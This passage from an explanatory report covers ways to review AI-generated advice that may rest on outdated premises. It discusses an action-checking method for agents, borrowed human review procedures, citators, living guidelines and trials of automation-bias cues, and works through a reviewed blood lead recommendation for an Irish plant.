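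The researchers tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. On the 417 harder tasks, the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4 percent without any checking and 84.7 percent with BlackSwan. The best earlier method completed 69.8 percent. In a separate comparison, with the model's reasoning mode turned off, the researchers varied the question the agent asked and whether it wrote its list before testing. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

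| Question the agent asked | List written first | No written list |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| What must be true for this action to be right? | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Having the agent look for ways it could be wrong made almost no difference unless it wrote them down first. Doing both added about 9 percentage points. This comparison covered only one model, but BlackSwan as a whole also improved results with three others.

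For three of the four models, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as the same agent without checks, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It rejected 54 percent of the actions it checked, compared with 8 percent for an earlier method that looked for supporting evidence. A needless rejection does less harm here than in the study of false presuppositions, because the agent can redraft the action before the user sees anything.

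BlackSwan checks actions, and the researchers did not test it on written advice. Applied to the battery plant, the same method would have the model write "the limit may have changed since 2023" before it opened the guidance page. The model would then have to look for a later law, because a page from 2023 cannot show whether the limit has changed since. When BlackSwan cannot settle a suspicion beforehand, it lets the action proceed. A model giving advice should instead state the open question so that the reader can look into it.

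Oh and colleagues also point out that searching for contrary evidence cannot resolve an ambiguous request. If the user's words have two reasonable meanings, the agent may raise the same suspicion about every new draft. They suggest that the agent ask the user when a suspicion keeps returning.

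## How people can review a recommendation

People have to settle some premises that automatic checks cannot. A program can look up a legal limit, but it may have no way to find out which factory the user means or whether a worker is pregnant. Several professions developed procedures for reviewing doubtful or changing premises long before language models existed. The evidence for those procedures comes mostly from human work, so applying them to a model's advice is reasonable but not yet proven. Researchers have tested other measures directly on AI advice: confidence signals, warnings, and having people make their own decision before seeing the advice.

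### Borrowed methods for finding premises

The key assumptions check is a standard exercise in US intelligence analysis. The CIA's handbook *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes four steps:

1. Write down the current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. Challenge each one by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
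4. Keep only the premises that the conclusion needs, and note what information would undermine them.

One of the handbook's questions is whether the assumption could have been true in the past but be less true now. Its example is the 2002 search for the Washington sniper, in which investigators assumed that a white man was acting alone and driving a white van. The attackers were actually two Black men in a blue car.

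This check is good at exposing unstated assumptions. A group reviewing the blood lead answer would probably write "US federal law applies" in the second step, and someone would object. But the check is a discussion, so it can miss a premise that everyone in the group believes. If they all learned the old limit of 70 µg/dL, they may mark it as solid without looking it up. Each premise the group accepts still needs an outside source.

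Assumption-based planning deals with premises that are true today but may not stay true. RAND, an American research organization, developed it for the US Army and published a guide in 1993. Suppose the battery plant in Ireland is designing a ventilation system that must last until 2035, on the premise that the limit is 30 µg/dL. The planners would:

1. List the premises whose failure would force a major change to the plan. The limit is one of them.
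2. Ask which of these could plausibly fail during the life of the plan. This one will fail on 1 January 2029, when the EU limit falls to 15.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or measurements that show a premise is weakening. A proposal to amend the directive would be one.
4. Take shaping actions, which make a premise more likely to hold. The plant can't control the law, but it can cut lead dust so that its readings stay below 15.
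5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for failure. The plant could buy a system that it can extend later.

The method is weaker on premises that were already false when the planning began, because its steps deal with future changes. It also depends on somebody watching the signposts, and some changes happen without warning. For example, when Chile dropped its visa requirement for Australians in 2025, the change took effect immediately.

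In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, a team imagines that its plan has already failed. Working alone, each member writes down reasons for the failure. The members then take turns reading their reasons aloud, and the team uses them to strengthen the plan. The team for the battery plant could be asked, "It is June 2027, and an inspector has found that we broke the rules on lead. What happened?" Somebody might write that the lead limit had changed, or that the assistant had mixed up two plants.

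People who first write down their doubts alone can raise ones they might keep to themselves in a meeting. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, people who ran a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who criticized it in other ways. A premortem doesn't test the objections it produces, so the loss of confidence doesn't show that they were right. In BlackSwan, the closest test with AI, an agent wrote down how its action could be wrong before checking, so the reviewer was a model rather than a person.

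### Borrowed methods for checking a source

Fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar web page by consulting other sites, a method that Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford named lateral reading. The two researchers watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 undergraduates evaluate websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study its content and design, which misled many of them. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to find out who was behind the site and what others had written about it. If a premise can go stale, the reader should also search for a newer version and for the official body that sets the rule.

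Two reputable pages on blood lead show why this is worth doing. Michigan State University's *2022 Lead Annual Report* describes Michigan as the only state with a lower permitted level for workers than the federal one. This became outdated when California's revised standard took effect in January 2025. *Blood Lead Level Guidance*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists California's health recommendations but not the revised standard. A reader who checked California's own material would find the change. Chan (2025), in *Basis for the New Lead PEL*, a presentation from the state's health department, gives a removal threshold of above 30 µg/dL for 2025 and above 20 µg/dL for 2026.

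Lateral reading can fail when many pages copy the same old figure, because their agreement looks like confirmation. A dated page from the regulator is better evidence than many undated summaries.

Lawyers use a citator, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, to find out how later courts treated a decision. If the citator shows a warning symbol beside the decision, the lawyer opens the later case to see which point it overruled. If the filing relies on that point, the lawyer has to remove the citation. The lawyer repeats the search shortly before filing.

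Reviewers often need to check whether a recommendation relies on outdated sources. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8 percent of lower-court decisions. Its research team decided not to base its search tool for defence lawyers on case law alone, because the tool could return decisions that were no longer good law. The team instead used earlier briefs and internal documents, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases.

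A citator catches overruled decisions and usually exposes invented ones, because it has no entry for them. It can't establish that a valid decision supports the argument, and it can be incomplete. Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, compared three citators in 2018 using 357 later references that at least one of them had marked as negative. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third of these, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a warning. When Shah and colleagues gave model judges a record with missing entries, the judges mistakenly treated the lack of an entry as proof that a document was in force.

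For statutes, the equivalent is a consolidated text, which merges a law with its amendments. Official consolidated texts can lag behind new amendments, and relying on a language model to produce one instead is risky. In earlier research that Shah and colleagues cite, language models produced an exact consolidated text for 50 percent of single amendments and 21 percent of chains of amendments.

### Living guidelines and what a new version leaves undone

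Medical societies often revise a guideline only every few years. The panel for a living guideline shortens that delay by searching for new studies at short, regular intervals and revising a single recommendation as soon as new evidence would change it, without rewriting the whole document. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) likewise names BMJ Best Practice and UpToDate, two reference works for doctors, as resources that add new evidence continuously.

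A doctor who opens the current online version of a living guideline is less likely to find a recommendation that experts have already abandoned. That benefit is lost if the doctor relies on a copy the hospital saved, or if an assistant retrieves last year's version. Even a recommendation in the current version may not fit a particular patient or country.

A model may still misapply the right version of a guideline. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline. Across 1,709 revisions, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change 98.0 percent of the time and gave clinically correct advice 91.6 percent of the time, but included everything important in the revision only 77.9 percent of the time. For the small model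 Qwen3-4B, the figures were 90.8, 80.2 and 58.5 percent.

Common errors in Qwen3-4B's answers included leaving out an essential condition, naming the wrong group of patients, and making the advice stronger or weaker than the guideline did. Some omissions were harmless, but two clinicians who examined 300 of the answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers to be clinically wrong. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence cut the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, but did not significantly increase the share of complete answers.

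After confirming that the model cited the current guideline, a reviewer should also compare the advice with the guideline's text on the patient group, the dose, the strength of the recommendation and any exceptions.

### The 2026 trial of 72 physicians

The most direct test of a review aid for AI advice is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues. The 72 physicians had all had training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

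- **Benchmark accuracy:** the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
- **A rating for the case:** a number and a traffic-light colour beside each recommendation came from the average confidence of three models.

According to the trial's registration, the three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the advising model was also one of the raters. The colour was red if the raters' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if all three had confidence scores of 100 percent, and orange for anything in between. The researchers wrote the recommendations into the system in advance, so differences in how physicians phrased their questions could not affect the result.

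Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Syfrah (2026) records from the registration that the best final diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable one earned 9, and each plausible alternative diagnosis, correct piece of evidence or correct next step earned 1. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). In the same research team's 2025 trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 percentage points, though the model and the participants were different.

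This is good evidence that the package helped, although the true benefit could be small. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the colours from that of the accuracy figure. The score also combines sound and flawed recommendations, so the 7.6-point gain alone does not show how much of the improvement came from rejecting errors.

The errors were also ones that other models could plausibly recognize. A stale premise is harder to recognize if all the raters learned it from the same old text. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 85 percent and a guideline has recently changed. The ratings in this table are invented, but the colours follow the trial's rules.

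| Recommendation | Confidence of the three models (%) | Average | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a planted error that all three recognize | 20, 35, 15 | 23 | Red |
| Outdated, and none of them knows about the change | 97, 96, 98 | 97 | Orange |
| Outdated, and one of them knows about the change | 97, 96, 10 | 68 | Red |
| Current, and none of them knows about the change | 30, 25, 35 | 30 | Red |

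In the second row, the outdated advice gets the same colour as most sound advice. In the last row, the system wrongly flags the correct recommendation and steers the physician back towards the old one. The third row is more encouraging, because one up-to-date model can bring the average below the threshold. Giving at least one rater the current guideline, instead of relying on its memory, would make that more likely.

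A high accuracy score on standard cases is also weak evidence about recommendations that changed last month. It could discourage people from checking, much as a falsely low error rate discouraged the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in a 2021 experiment that Blanchard and colleagues include in their review. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they did not eliminate it, and participants liked the most effective designs least.

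Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a finding first did not make them slower.

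Neither experiment used a language model or outdated facts. The method also has a particular weakness with stale premises, because a safety officer who remembers the old limit will write it down and may take a matching answer as confirmation. Before opening the answer, the officer could instead list the facts to look up, such as "current limit in Ireland" and "date it took effect". The officer would still start independently but would not judge the answer against an old memory.

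### Warnings and disclaimers

Blanchard and colleagues have doubts about general warnings, partly because of an experiment in which medical students saw either ChatGPT's standard notice about mistakes or no notice. The notice did not change how the students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another study, encouraging people to consider sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

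In an experiment covering three kinds of task, by contrast, people found more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately after reading descriptions of where it tended to fail. A comparable notice for a stale premise could be "This answer uses a 2023 page, but limits for lead changed in 2026." The reader would then know which fact to look up, although none of these experiments tested a warning about dates.

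A disclaimer may not protect the organization that publishes the advice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### The blood lead answer, reviewed

Suppose a plant in Ireland received the US-based answer about a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL and reviewed it on 5 December 2026. The plant and its laboratory report are invented, but the rules and medical recommendations are real.

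| Premise | Necessary? | Source, date and jurisdiction | Check | Result | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reading is 15 µg/dL | Yes | Laboratory report on a sample from 20 November 2026, Ireland | Compare the value, unit and date | Confirmed; the report gives 150 µg/L, which is the same level | None |
| The US federal rule applies | Yes | None; the model added it | Ask where the workers are | False | Discard the US legal advice |
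| The federal thresholds are the ones the model gave | No, because the plant is in Ireland | OSHA rule, 1978, United States | None | Left unchecked | None |
| The thresholds are in force when the employer acts | Yes, for the Irish thresholds that replace the US ones | EU directive, March 2024; Irish limit, 10 April 2026 | Read the official texts, including the transitional dates | Limit of 30 until the end of 2028, then 15; surveillance above 9 | Arrange medical surveillance |
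| A legal threshold is the right test | Yes | None; the model added it | Compare the law with medical guidance | False for protecting health | Repeat the blood test within two months |
| No worker needs a stricter threshold | Yes | None; the model added it | Ask the plant's doctor | Unverified | The doctor advises anyone who is or may become pregnant |

The first check includes the unit because sources use different units. *The Impact of Blood Lead and Its Interaction with Occupational Factors* gives a World Health Organization level for action of 50 µg/L. That equals 5 µg/dL, but a hurried reader could mistake it for 50 µg/dL.

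The fourth check uses the official text because summaries can confuse one type of rule with another. *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension*, a position paper from a European medical society, describes 4.5 µg/dL as a limit for women of childbearing age, but in the directive it is a threshold for medical surveillance.

The fifth premise fails because the American thresholds had a narrower aim. According to CDC's *PLEA Workgroup Report to LEPAC* (2024), regulators in the late 1970s wanted to keep most workers below 40 µg/dL and almost all below 60, to prevent obvious lead poisoning. Current medical advice is stricter. According to the CDC page, the American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine recommends a new test every two months for readings from 10 to 19. The page also advises pregnant women not to exceed 5. These are American recommendations,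 so the plant's doctor should confirm that they suit Irish practice.

The revised advice is to arrange medical surveillance now, test again by 20 January 2027, and ask the doctor about workers who need stricter protection. Asking where the plant was changed the advice more than any other check, and it required no research.

If the plant were in Michigan instead, 15 would be exactly the level at which the employer must start testing every two months.

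### What to record so that advice can expire

The reviewed advice will go out of date too. A later reader can tell when only if the written recommendation includes more than its conclusion. For the Irish plant, the record could look like this:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Arrange medical surveillance and repeat the blood tests |
| Scope | Workers at the Irish plant with a reading of 15 µg/dL on 20 November 2026 |
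| Necessary legal premise | Limit of 30 µg/dL; surveillance above 9 |
| Source | Official Irish text and EU directive, with saved copies |
| Validity period | 10 April 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Last check | 5 December 2026, by the safety officer, against the official text |
| Still unverified | Whether any worker is or may become pregnant |
| Review triggers | A new blood result, a pregnancy, a change to the law or new medical guidance |
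| Person responsible | The plant's safety officer |
| Expiry date | 20 January 2027 |

The record gives the period in which the rule applies, as a label on a retrieved document does. It should list the adoption date separately if the rule takes effect on a different date. *JobBench* (2026), a set of professional tasks for AI agents, includes an example about lead in American drinking water. The government completed a rule with a lower action level in October 2024, but the new level did not yet apply to the monitoring periods in the task.

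The expiry date should be the earliest date on which any necessary premise ends or needs another check. If a rule has no known end date, the reviewer can estimate how long to wait before checking it again. Let ρ be the average number of changes per year for similar rules, and r the highest acceptable chance that the rule has changed unnoticed. Rearranging the earlier formula for the risk of a change gives

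time until the next check = −ln(1 − r) ÷ ρ.

If similar rules change once every ten years and the plant accepts a 5 percent risk, the next check is due after 0.051 ÷ 0.1, or about half a year. For the lead advice, that would be June 2027. But the advice expires on 20 January 2027, because the next blood test comes before both that check and the known change to the limit in January 2029. If the advice depended on four such rules that changed independently, their combined rate would be 0.4 changes per year, and the plant would need to check them all about every seven weeks.

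A review trigger is an event that should reopen a recommendation, even if its review date hasn't arrived. For example, if a worker tells the doctor in December that she is pregnant, the plant should reopen the advice that day. Each trigger needs a named person who would hear about the event, because the trigger has no effect if nobody is watching for it.

The record should include a copy of each source as well as a link. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive 87 official medical pages automatically, 48 blocked the attempt or were unavailable. If a rule later changes, a reader can use the saved copy to compare the old version with the new one.
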